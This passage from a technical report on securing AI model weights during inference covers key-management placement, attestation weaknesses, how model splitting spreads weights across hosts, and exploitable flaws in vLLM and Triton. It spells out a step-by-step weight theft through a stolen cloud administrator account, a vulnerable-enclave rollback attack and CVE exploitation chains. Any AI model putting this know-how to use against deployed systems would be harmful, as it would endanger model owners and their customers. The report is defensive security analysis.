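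Nvidia's marketing material, *Confidential AI Solutions*, says that SpaceXAI, working with Dell, and the voice AI company Deepgram, working with Fortanix, use Nvidia's confidential computing to protect model weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a comparable open-source design that ships encrypted weights in the package format cloud software normally uses. Red Hat says the design is not part of a supported product.

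### Where the KMS runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS:

| Location | What the owner gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the owner's account | Convenience, and often built-in support for attestation | The provider, or a thief with the owner's cloud account, can obtain the data key |
| A KMS on the owner's own machine | A stolen cloud account no longer gives control of the policy | The owner has to secure the KMS and its network connection, and check attestations correctly |
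| A KMS inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE, and no outside connection is necessary | The owner still has to build the KMS, and the TEE may have nowhere permanent to store the key |

AWS tells customers who attest to a service outside AWS that they must write their own code to receive, parse and validate attestation documents. A mistake in that code could let a malicious image pass as an approved one.

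An owner-run KMS prevents a thief who has only the cloud account from editing the policy. The paper says it eliminates the risk of a thief doing so, but a bribed administrator of the owner's KMS could still change its rules. The location of the KMS also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if another party controls the KMS and only software policies protect it, the owner can't be sure that party is unable to decrypt the weights. In Nvidia's process, the developer loads the keys into an "on-prem" KMS, so the warning applies if that means the customer's premises.

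The paper reads RAND as making a KMS inside the TEE effectively the only option for SL4 and SL5. Some enclaves lose all their data when they stop, so a KMS in one of them would have to run permanently and keep its keys in encrypted memory. Upgrades are also awkward, because somebody has to approve a new version of the software before it can inherit the old version's keys, and that person gains indirect access to the weights.

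The owner also has to trust whoever checks the attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, demonstrates a system in which an Intel service checks the attestation and issues a token. A key broker then compares the token with its policy, and the KMS applies a separate policy. A thief who edits one policy may still be stopped by the other. The owner relies on Intel for both the processor and the check. With the AWS system, the owner relies on one company for the signed attestation, the check and the key.

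### A stolen administrator account

Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the weakness of a cloud KMS with a stolen AWS administrator account. Suppose the key's policy allows decryption only from a machine with an approved hash, and the attestation hardware has no flaws. The theft could then go like this:

1. The thief logs in as the administrator and finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket.
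2. The thief looks up which KMS key protects them.
3. The thief adds a rule to the key's policy that allows the stolen account to decrypt without an attestation.
4. The thief sends the wrapped data key to the KMS and receives the unwrapped key in reply.
5. The thief downloads the ciphertext and decrypts it on another computer.

The thief does not need access to an accelerator, a model server or a TEE. Attestation gives no protection here because the thief has removed the requirement for it.

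Under some configurations, the thief could skip the third step. If the owner creates a key without writing a policy, AWS applies a default policy that gives the owner's account full access to the key, including decryption. AWS suggests removing decryption from this grant. If that is the only change, the account can still edit the policy, so the thief could restore the permission.

A single loose rule can also make a strict one ineffective, because a request usually needs only one rule that allows it. The security scanner Prowler has a check for this, *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, which requires an attestation condition on every rule that allows decryption with keys for enclaves.

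Bartock and colleagues write that the machine in their demonstration must have an up-to-date trusted computing base, but their printed policy sets that requirement to "false". The policy also lists no approved software hash, so as printed it appears to accept any program inside an Intel TEE. The demonstration protects only a small diabetes model and takes other shortcuts to keep the setup simple, but using the same policy to protect a valuable model would be a serious risk.

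An owner who stays with a cloud KMS can make the theft harder. Keeping the keys and the encrypted weights in separate accounts forces the thief to compromise both, and requiring two people to approve any policy change means one stolen login is not enough. Logs help with investigation, and AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* explains how to monitor enclaves' requests. An alert about the policy change is more useful than a record of the decryption, because the thief needs only one successful request.

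### Retired software that still passes

Attested release can also fail when no attacker has changed the policy. For example, version 1 of an enclave program might have a flaw that lets a malformed file take control of it. The owner fixes the flaw in version 2 and adds the new hash to the policy, but doesn't remove the old one. An attacker who controls the host then starts version 1 on genuine hardware. The attestation is accurate and the hash is on the approved list, so the KMS releases the data key. The attacker uses the old flaw to run code inside the enclave and read the weights.

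Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The remedy is to remove the old hash from the policy, but the owner may want to keep it for a while, either because some machines still run the old version during a gradual upgrade or because engineers may need to roll back if the new one fails. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to "preserve rollback values" when they update the virtual machine's software. After a security fix, the owner can keep those values on file, but the KMS should stop accepting them.

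Some key-release policies make it harder to retire old enclave images. Anjuna, a security company, documents an AWS measurement that identifies the certificate used to sign an enclave image. A policy that checks only that measurement accepts every image signed with the certificate, including vulnerable ones. The owner doesn't have to update the policy with each release, but has to replace the certificate to exclude an old image. Old firmware creates the same problem at a lower level, which is why the "false" setting in the NIST draft matters.

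### Stolen ciphertext and new keys

Owners can store encrypted weights under weaker protection than unencrypted ones because the ciphertext is unreadable without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may still copy the ciphertext and keep it in case the key later leaks, or a mathematical advance or a quantum computer breaks the encryption.

The release of the key may be easier to attack than the encryption of the weights. Cryptographers expect AES, the standard method for encrypting large files, to withstand known quantum attacks with a 256-bit key. In Bartock and colleagues' demonstration, however, the machine's one-time keys use RSA, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. A thief who had recorded the release of the data key might then recover that key. If the model were ten years old by then, it would probably have little commercial value, but any dangerous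 knowledge in it could still be useful.

Replacing keys offers limited protection once a data key has leaked. Replacing the key-encryption key takes little work because the KMS only has to wrap the 32-byte data key again, but the encrypted weights stay the same, so anyone who already has the data key can still read them. Replacing the data key means encrypting the whole terabyte again and distributing the new file. Even then, a thief who has the old file and the old data key can still decrypt the model.

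Destroying old keys can be more useful, because once the owner has destroyed every copy of an old key-encryption key, someone who later breaks into the KMS can't unwrap the data key for ciphertext stolen years earlier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same KMS key. Using separate keys for copies of a single model has limited value, because every copy contains the same weights and a thief needs only one key and the matching ciphertext. Separate keys for different models have a clearer benefit, since a leaked key then exposes only one model.

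AES-GCM, a common form of AES, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one message, so a one-terabyte weight file must be split into at least 15 messages. Each message encrypted under the same data key must have a different nonce, because reusing one can reveal information about the weights and let an attacker forge ciphertext.

### Taking the KMS offline

Machines need the KMS only while they load the model. For particularly risky models with strictly controlled access, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. A thief with a stolen login would then have to wait until the KMS was connected, when staff are more likely to be watching and an unexpected request would stand out.

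This makes serving somewhat less reliable. If the KMS is unavailable, machines that have already loaded the model can keep serving it, but one that restarts has to wait. Nvidia's acceptance tests require the workload to fail in this case instead of starting without permission. Similarly, disabling a key stops new machines from loading the model but leaves the weights in the memory of those already running.

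Whether it is practical to keep the KMS offline between key requests depends on how often machines load the model. If a service had 1,000 machines and each restarted once a month, one of them would need the key about every 45 minutes. The owner would have to connect the KMS automatically, and an attacker who could trigger a restart might be able to bring the KMS online. With ten machines restarting at the same rate, the key would be needed about once every three days, so a staff member could approve each connection by hand.

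## How many machines hold the weights once a model is split and replicated?

Each machine that receives the data key holds plaintext weights, but not necessarily the whole model. An intruder on one host (a server and its accelerators, often eight) may find a complete copy, half of one or only a small part. Operators choose how to distribute the model across hosts mainly for speed and cost rather than security.

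### Three ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism cuts every weight table into slices and gives each accelerator one slice of each. The accelerators work on the same tokens at once and combine their partial results several times per layer. If eight accelerators share the trillion-weight model from the earlier example, each holds 125 GB, an eighth of every layer, and can't produce a token without the other seven.

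GPUs that split a model by tensor parallelism exchange data so often that engineers prefer to keep them in one host, which then holds all the weights. vLLM's maintainers did not expect tensor parallelism across several hosts to be common, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The default setup in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a page of serving instructions, puts all 671 billion of that model's weights on eight GPUs.

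Pipeline parallelism cuts the model between layers. One host might run layers 1 to 50 and pass the activations to a second host, which runs layers 51 to 100. Only 32 kilobytes per token cross the cut, so the link can be much slower than the links inside a host. Each host holds half of the layers intact. That half can't be used alone to answer questions, but a thief with a lot of computing power could start from it to train the rest.

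Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest models today. In most layers of such a model, a small selector sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. *ExpertPlex* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts make up 95% to 98% of all weights in three recent models. Each accelerator holds some of the experts from every layer, and usually a full copy of the much smaller attention weights. When a token needs an expert on another accelerator, its activations travel there and the result travels back.

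The table assumes a 1 TB model on hosts with eight accelerators each. In the last row, experts make up 95% of the weights.

| Method | One accelerator holds | One host holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism on one host | An eighth of every layer, 125 GB | The whole model |
| Pipeline parallelism over two hosts, with tensor parallelism inside each | An eighth of half the layers, 62.5 GB | Half the layers, 500 GB |
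| Expert parallelism over four hosts | 1/32 of the experts and all the attention weights, about 80 GB | A quarter of the experts and all the attention weights, about 290 GB |

An incomplete set of experts may still be worth stealing. Engineers sometimes delete a large share of a model's experts to make it cheaper to run, and the smaller model can still do narrower tasks well.

GPUs with more memory and more compact number formats reduce the need to split a model. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that the model needs four Nvidia GB300 GPUs at one byte per weight, but runs on two in a four-bit format. A host with four of these GPUs could hold two complete four-bit copies.

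### Prefill and decode pools

Prefill is limited mainly by how fast the hardware does arithmetic, and decode mainly by how fast it reads memory. A long prefill can delay answers already being generated. Disaggregated serving avoids this delay by running the two phases on separate pools of machines, which *ASAP* (2026) calls standard practice in production-grade serving software. *ELDR* (2026) describes a router that assigns each request to a prefill machine and a decode machine, which determines where the prompt's KV cache goes after prefill.

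The prefill and decode pools each need the whole model because both phases use all the layers. To compute the keys and values for layer 60, prefill needs the output of layer 59, which depends on every layer before it. Decode then sends every new token through the same layers, since the KV cache covers only the tokens before it. Wu and colleagues write, "Each prefill or decode instance must hold a complete model replica". An instance here is a group of accelerators that together serve one copy of the model. Dynamo, Nvidia's serving framework, can even run both phases of a request on decode GPUs when that suits the workload.

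*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design that could weaken this rule. Prefill runs most of a long prompt through only the first half of the layers, because the second half takes its long-range keys and values from the model's midpoint. The end of the prompt must still go through the second half. If the decode machines did that part, the prefill machines would need little more than half of the model.

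A deployment can also separate the work by putting attention and experts on different machines. In the version analysed in *Should You Split Decode?* (2026), one pool keeps the KV cache and computes attention, and another holds the experts. Activations cross between the pools twice per expert layer for every new token. *ReviveMoE* (2026) describes a serving platform, xDeepServe, that can run this way. The attention machines then hold only a few percent of the weights, but they still count as weight holders.

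Wu and colleagues go further and let prefill and decode share one set of experts, which removes over 95% of the duplicate weights. They aimed for efficiency, and report completing up to twice as much work within the response-time targets as with ordinary disaggregation. Fewer copies should also give a thief fewer targets. However, a single host in their design can contain attention GPUs for both phases as well as expert GPUs, so the most exposed host might hold about as much of the weights as before.

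### Draft models and standby copies

Speculative decoding adds a smaller draft model that proposes the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. The drafter in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has three layers and predicts five tokens at once. A drafter normally shares accelerators with the main model, so no additional machines hold weights, but its code runs on the machines that hold the main weights. The drafter's own weights are a separate secret, though less valuable because a drafter alone is a weak model.

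Standby copies add to the number of machines that hold the weights. An operator that expects sudden surges in demand may keep some instances loaded and idle. An idle copy is as useful to a thief as a busy one, and it may be a better target, because copying a terabyte out of a busy machine could slow customers' answers and attract attention.

### DeepSeek's layout

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so it risked little by describing its service in unusual detail. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* relays DeepSeek's account of serving V3 and R1, two models of the same design, over 24 hours in February 2025. Every host had eight H800 GPUs. Each instance had 288 expert slots per layer for the model's 256 selectable experts and 32 duplicates of busy ones. DeepSeek also copied each layer's "shared" expert, which processes every token, onto every GPU.

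| | Prefill instance | Decode instance |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 4 | 18 |
| GPUs | 32 | 144 |
| Selectable experts per GPU, in each layer | 9 | 2 |
| Most of the 256 experts that one host can hold | 72 (28%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fewest hosts that can hold all 256 | 4 | 16 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. They suggest that a thief would do better to attack the prefill pool, where four hosts are enough to get the whole model, than the decode pool, where it takes at least 16. DeepSeek spread the model this widely to increase throughput and reduce delays, and the protection against a thief with only one host is a side effect.

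The number of copies can be estimated from the traffic figures. The service took in 608 billion tokens that day at about 73,700 tokens per second per prefill host, which requires about 95 hosts. It produced 168 billion tokens at about 14,800 per second per decode host, which requires about 131. The total matches the average of 226.75 hosts that DeepSeek reported. These hosts make up roughly 24 prefill instances and 7 decode instances, or about 31 full copies of one model or the other on 1,800 GPUs. The peak was 278 hosts.

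At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved some of these hosts to research and training. An owner with secret weights would have to erase them from each host before a researcher's program started there, and make sure the program left nothing behind before the host went back to serving customers.

More recent hardware can again put several copies of the weights in one rack. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports an experiment with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro in which a single Nvidia rack held five prefill instances of 8 GPUs each and one decode instance of 16, making six full copies on 56 GPUs. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) gives a similar example, with three prefill and three decode instances filling a 72-GPU rack.

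### The odds for 80 copies

Suppose a company serves the 1 TB model with one copy on each eight-accelerator host. It runs 20 prefill and 60 decode instances, so it has 80 full copies spread over 640 accelerators, each holding 125 GB of weights. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking over any given host in a year, independently of the others.

The probability that all 80 hosts stay safe is 0.999⁸⁰, or 92.3%. The probability that at least one full copy is exposed is therefore about 7.7%. Eight standby hosts would raise it to 8.4%. (An exposed copy isn't yet a stolen one, since the attacker still has to get a terabyte out of the data centre.)

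Now suppose that the company uses 160 smaller hosts with four accelerators each, and splits every copy of the model across two hosts. The number of accelerators stays the same, but a thief now needs both halves of the weights. The halves can come from different copies, because every first half is identical and so is every second half. The thief therefore has to succeed on at least one of the 80 hosts that hold each half, which has a probability of 7.7% of 7.7%, or about 0.6%. If both halves had to come from the same copy, the probability would be only about 0.008%.

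Splitting therefore reduces the risk about 13-fold in this example. It helps much less if the hosts are poorly defended. With a 1-in-100 chance per host, the probability is 55% for whole copies and 31% for halves.

The calculation also assumes that a host with half of the model can't fetch the other half. This assumption fails if one data key encrypts the whole file, because an intruder on a host with the first half could use that key to decrypt the second. For the split to add any security, the owner has to encrypt each half with a separate data key and release each key only to the hosts that need it.

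### When every host runs the same image

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the example. Operators normally install the same software image on every host, because maintaining dozens of different images would be a lot of work. An attack that exploits a flaw in that image may therefore work on every host. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records such a flaw in a vLLM service for transferring KV caches. An attacker could take control of the server by sending it malicious data. Every host that ran an affected version with this service switched on would have been vulnerable.

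Suppose there is also a 1% chance per year that an attacker finds a flaw that gives access to every host. The table shows the probability that a full set of weights is exposed when 80 hosts hold each piece of the model.

| Hosts per copy | Independent break-ins only | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.004% | 1.0% |

The shared flaw keeps the probability of theft at 1% or higher however many pieces the model is split into, although a four-way split would make theft look almost impossible if hosts were compromised independently. Past two or three hosts per copy, the owner would therefore gain more from finding flaws in the image than from splitting the model again. All the numbers are invented, but any plausible probability for a shared flaw would have the same effect.

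Shared administrators and passwords create the same problem as shared software. An owner could recover some independence by using different administrators and credentials for the hosts that hold each half of the model. But the two halves still have to exchange data constantly, so an intruder on one host already has a network connection to the other.

### What crosses the links

Splitting and replicating a model creates several channels between accelerators and hosts, most of which carry no weights. The sizes below are for the trillion-weight example.

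| Channel | What it carries | Weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Between tensor-parallel accelerators | Partial results from every layer | No |
| Between pipeline stages | Activations, 32 kB per token | No |
| To experts and back | Activations and the experts' outputs | No |
| From prefill to decode | KV cache, about 0.4 GB for a 1,000-token question | No |
| Copying experts or whole models between accelerators | Weight tables | Yes |
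| Fetching lookup tables from host memory | Rows of weights | Yes |

The channels without weights can still expose customers' conversations. The KV cache can also remain stored after the transfer. *FlashOffloading* (2026) describes a system that writes it to the decode host's ordinary memory, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes storing it on disk for later requests that begin with the same text. Traffic to and from experts also poses a smaller risk to the weights, because someone who recorded enough of an expert's inputs and outputs could train an imitation of it, much as a customer could solve for the weight tables in the Talaria design.

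vLLM's *Security* warns that traffic between hosts is "insecure by default", including KV cache transfers and the traffic of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism (where several copies or part-copies share the requests). PyTorch, which carries much of this traffic, sends it unencrypted, has no authorization step and accepts connections from anywhere. Its developers chose this design for performance. vLLM tells operators to put the hosts on an isolated network and block the internal ports with a firewall.

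Isolation depends on correct configuration, and vLLM itself has got this wrong. The flawed KV transfer service described above was meant to listen only on a private address the operator chose, but it listened on every network the host was connected to. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a channel for tensor parallelism across hosts. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202*, anyone with network access could have listened to customers' requests on that channel. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) explains that the company's own products restrict vLLM hosts to an isolated network by default.

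llm-d, an open-source system for serving models on clusters, builds on vLLM, as Red Hat (2025) describes, so it inherits these defaults unless the operator adds protection. Nvidia's Dynamo and Mooncake, another open-source system, typically transfer KV caches by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its processor. Standard RDMA requires a key for each region of memory but sends that key unencrypted. An operator should therefore assume that this traffic needs an isolated network as well, unless the accelerators or the network encrypt it.

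Other machines that share the hardware could also be a threat. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) consider a neighbouring host that reaches the accelerators' memory through badly separated RDMA regions, and another tenant's GPU on the same accelerator network. They cite an earlier attack in which a host not involved in serving the model copied the contents of HBM without interrupting the service. They give less evidence for the GPU route, describing only "potential visibility" into a neighbour's memory.

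Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the weights in memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. This doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the host's operating system or can read the map of where the weights are. They describe the aim as making theft harder, not keeping the weights secret.

### Weights that move between hosts

Some systems copy weights between accelerators while the service is running. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few experts may receive far more tokens than the rest, and the accelerators that hold them slow everything down. The system in *ISER-MoE* copies these busy experts into spare slots on other accelerators. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes changing where experts are placed without pausing inference, and putting experts on the same host if they are often used together. Grouping experts this way could also make the weights on a single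 host more useful to a thief.

Moving experts between hosts undermines the protection of splitting. A host may hold only 6% of the experts at any moment, but it can hold a different 6% next week. An intruder who stays on that host can save each expert as it arrives and may eventually collect most of the model without attacking a second machine. An intruder who can trigger the copying might do so much sooner.

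DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moves weights over the network for a different reason. Its lookup tables, which serve as a memory for short runs of tokens, contain 196 billion weights, or about 196 GB at one byte each. The tables stay in host memory, and the system fetches the rows it needs by RDMA during inference. A loader that clears host memory after startup (section 3) would not protect these weights, because they have to remain there while the model is in service.

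An owner who relies on the split for security could fix each expert's location, or let each host receive experts only from a short approved list. This may reduce performance only slightly. In the *ISER-MoE* tests, copying busy experts raised output per GPU by 1.4% to 1.9% and cut the response time of slow requests by about 3% to 4%.

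## Does code that parses user input run beside the weights?

The common open-source model servers usually run their parsers, the code that reads a customer's request and prepares it for the model, on the same host as the weights, though often in a separate process with its own memory. This gives attackers one way to break into the host, because a parser has to read whatever data a customer sends.

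### The processes in a model server

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds of process. The API server receives requests over the web, converts text into tokens, loads images and video, and streams the answer back. The engine core schedules requests and manages the KV cache. Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads that GPU's share of the weights and runs the model. With four GPUs, a vLLM server has six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

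| Task | vLLM process | Input from the customer | Weights in its memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving requests | API server | Raw request | No |
| Chat template and tokenizer | API server | Text | No |
| Image and video decoding | API server | Media files, or links to them | No |
| Output-grammar compiler | Probably the engine core | A description of the answer's format | No |
| Scheduling | Engine core | Token numbers and settings | No |
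| Running the model | GPU worker | Token numbers and processed images | Yes |

The chat template joins the messages of a conversation into the single text that the model expects. When customers want answers in a fixed format, such as JSON, the output-grammar compiler turns their description of the format into rules about which tokens may come next. vLLM's overview does not specify which process runs the compiler, but a flaw from 2026, described below, suggests that it runs on the engine's side.

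The processes communicate through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. According to *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, a code walkthrough, the API server and the engine core exchange messages in msgpack, a compact format for plain data. The *ATOM architecture guide* describes a similar layout for AMD's own engine. SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM also use ZeroMQ.

In the popular Python backend of Triton, Nvidia's general-purpose model server, a C++ component handles the request and a separate "stub" process loads and runs the model. The two communicate through shared memory, which both can read and change. This is fast, but a bug in the C++ component can directly alter data that the model's process relies on.

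### What a process boundary protects

The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a bug that leaks a few bytes from vLLM's API server may expose a user's prompt but not the weights. This boundary is much weaker against an intruder who can run code in the API server. The processes normally all run under one user account, which can usually read the weight files and use the host's credentials. If the files are encrypted, the intruder may still be able to request the data key, because attestation shows only how the host started. On some systems, the intruder could also attach a debugger to a worker and read its memory.

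vLLM's developers split the server to separate its functions and increase throughput, so it's not surprising that the split makes a poor security barrier. An operator can strengthen it by giving the API server its own account, with no access to the weight files, the GPUs or the keys. This works only as long as the intruder can't gain control of the operating system or escape from the container around the process.

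Features that speed up restarts can weaken the boundary further. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) introduces a permanent process for SGLang that keeps the weights in GPU memory and lets a new engine use them without copying. This cut the time to load Ling-2.6-1T, a trillion-parameter model, from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. NVIDIA describes a similar service for vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM that lets several engines read the same physical copy. The operator has to control which processes can connect to such a service, because an intruder who could pass as a new engine would get the weights just as quickly.

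### How a malformed request becomes running code

Media files are complicated. An image file may contain its dimensions, compressed sections of varying length, and references from one part of the file to another. Many decoders are written in C or C++, which do not automatically check whether a program stays within the memory it has set aside. If a file gives a false length and the decoder uses it without checking, the decoder may write part of the file over neighbouring memory. That memory can include the address of the code the process will run next, so an attacker who replaces it with a suitable address can take control of the process. Operating systems load programs at random addresses to make this harder.

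Deserialization, which rebuilds an object from bytes sent by another program, can be dangerous even without a memory error. In Python's pickle format, those bytes can include instructions to call functions, so anyone who can send a pickle to a program that loads it can run code in that program.

### Two flaws within reach of a request

Besides text, vLLM can accept prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model would otherwise look up for each token. Customers send them as a tensor, a table of numbers, in a format that the PyTorch library can load. The maintainers' advisory on CVE-2025-62164, OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), explains that vLLM did not check these tensors properly. A sparse tensor lists only its nonzero entries and their positions. PyTorch did not check by default that the positions were inside the table, so a false position could make vLLM write outside it. Such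 a write could crash the server and potentially let an attacker run code.

vLLM was already loading the tensors in PyTorch's restricted mode, which blocks the function calls that make pickles dangerous, but the restriction didn't cover false positions. The maintainers' first fix was to turn prompt embeddings off by default. As OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) records, the missing check arrived only in version 0.13.0, so an operator who had turned the feature back on was still exposed to crashes until then.

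GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) confirms a more serious flaw in vLLM's video processing. An error message about an invalid image revealed a memory address, and the decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format, could write past the end of its buffer. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the leaked address cuts the guesses an attacker needs from 4 billion to about 8. Together, the two mistakes let an attacker run commands on the server by sending it a link to a malicious video.

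Requiring an API key did not prevent the attack, because one route into the server processed the video before checking the key. Servers without a video model were not affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists no adequate workaround other than installing the fix. The faulty decoder came from two outside libraries, OpenCV and FFmpeg, so a review of only vLLM's own code would have missed half of the problem.

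In vLLM's current layout, either flaw would first give an attacker control of the API server. The attacker would still have to get from there to the weights, which are on the same host.

### Flaws between the processes

An attacker can also target the messages that processes and hosts send each other. In affected versions, vLLM's integration with the KV transfer system Mooncake sent pickles over ZeroMQ with no protection. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444*, the connections accepted traffic from every network the host was on. A customer could not exploit this flaw through an ordinary request, but anyone who could reach the internal port could run code on the host.

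The same mistake turned up in many other projects. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how the security company Oligo found pickles sent over unprotected ZeroMQ connections, first in Meta's Llama Stack and then in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

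Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. The company sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has a reason to exaggerate the problem's scale. But several of the projects changed their code in response, which makes the flaw itself well established. As of November 2025, Lumelsky considered SGLang's fixes incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve still vulnerable.

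Meta fixed the problem by replacing pickle with JSON, Modular by replacing it with msgpack, and vLLM by making a newer engine the default. Nvidia added a cryptographic check that each message comes from a sender with the right key. This keeps out strangers on the network, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who had taken over a legitimate sender, because that process has the key. If the messages are still pickles, the intruder could sign a malicious one and run code in the process that receives it. JSON and msgpack are better here because they carry data and not function calls.

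The Triton flaws also involved communication between processes. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the Wiz security researchers who found them, describes an error message that revealed the name of a private region of shared memory. Triton also has a public feature that lets customers name a memory region for it to use, and it did not check whether that region was private. An attacker without an account could therefore read and change the memory shared by the C++ component and the model's process. Wiz withheld the final steps of the attack but says they could lead to complete control of the server, and lists model theft among the consequences.

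Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes another flaw in how Triton handles messages between processes. An attacker who combined it with other flaws could run code as root. Root can override ordinary permissions, so running the processes under separate user accounts would then give little protection.

The table uses CVSS scores, a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10. Triton's score comes from *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The scores are only a rough guide, as The Hacker News (2025) lists both 6.3 and 9.3 for the original flaw in Meta's software.

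| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM prompt embeddings (CVE-2025-62164) | Access to the API | 8.8, high | Off by default from 0.11.1, check added in 0.13.0 |
| vLLM video decoding (CVE-2026-22778) | A server with a video model | 9.8, critical | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM with Mooncake (CVE-2025-32444) | A route to an internal port | Critical | 0.8.5 |
| TensorRT-LLM, part of ShadowMQ (CVE-2025-23254) | Access to an internal connection | 9.3, critical | Check on the sender of each message |
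| Triton (CVE-2025-23319 and two others) | Network access to the server | 8.1, high, for the main flaw | 25.07 |

### Later flaws in vLLM

Several vLLM flaws that became known later in 2026 were milder, but they affect how much an operator can rely on the server's defences. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a way to bypass the API key check, rated 9.1 for severity, in every vLLM version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. That range includes the versions with the prompt-embedding flaw, so an attacker who knew about both would not have needed a key unless a separate gateway also checked requests.

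Another entry in the NixOS tracker concerns the output-grammar compiler. Customers can describe a format with a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. vLLM set no time limit for compiling it, so a single bad pattern could hang an inference worker indefinitely. Version 0.24.0 fixed the problem. Ecosyste.ms (2026) lists a flaw that let a single text request stop a worker if the model also accepted images. These flaws interrupt the service without giving an attacker control, but they show that customers' input can trigger bugs beyond the API server.

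All the servers in these cases are open source, so outsiders can find and publish their flaws. Frontier developers mostly do not disclose what they run. Some may use modified versions of these programs, and others may have written their own. Lumelsky notes that SGLang's own list of adopters includes xAI. The cases are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes found in inference software that changes quickly, but they don't show whether a particular company's service has the same flaws. A private server could have fewer bugs, or similar bugs that nobody outside has been able to report.

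### Moving the parsers to another host

The most effective remedy is to run the parsers on machines that don't hold the weights. An attacker who exploits a video decoder there can read customers' prompts and send input to the model server, but does not get the weights, as long as the parsing machine has no permissions over the GPU hosts.

Software that moves parsing out of the model server already exists, mainly because the separation makes better use of the GPUs. PyTorch's *SMG* presents Shepherd Model Gateway, which handles tokenizing, image preparation and the parsing of answers outside the model server. Its developers found that tokenizing slowed production services. Both vLLM and SGLang called their tokenizers through Python, which has a lock that lets only one thread run Python code at a time, so GPUs sat idle waiting for input. The gateway sends tokens to the model server and receives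 tokens in return.

vLLM now supports a similar split. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes a front end that needs no GPU and a model server that takes in and returns only tokens. vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* covers the return path, including the code that converts tokens into text and recognises the model's requests to use tools. Nvidia's Dynamo can prepare images and video in its front end too, according to NVIDIA's *vLLM Local Deployment Examples*.

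Operators who adopt these tools for speed may not get the security benefit, because the front end can still run on a GPU host. Sessionize's *Disaggregated Tokenization*, the summary of a talk about llm-d, proposes running vLLM's front end as a sidecar, a helper that runs alongside another program and usually shares its machine. This separates the parsers from the weights if the other program is a router on a separate host, but not if it is the model server.

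Moving the media loader off the GPU host also limits which internal machines customers can reach through it. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes how vLLM fetched customer-supplied links in a way that let customers direct its requests to unintended addresses. A GPU host often sits on an internal network with few defences between machines. A separate download machine can be restricted to the internet and the front end.

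### What crosses to the model server

Moving parsing to a separate front end is less useful if the model server has to parse something equally complicated that the front end sends it. Token numbers are easy to check. If there are 150,000 possible tokens, the model server only has to confirm that each number is between 0 and 149,999 and that the prompt is not too long.

Images take more space but can be almost as simple. The front end can decode an image and send the colour values in a fixed order. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and two bytes per value, takes 6.3 MB. The model server checks that it has received exactly this many bytes and copies them to the GPU. A service could support several image sizes by giving each one a number. The prompt-embedding flaw shows the risk of a more flexible format, because it involved a table of numbers in which the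 sender could specify where each number went.

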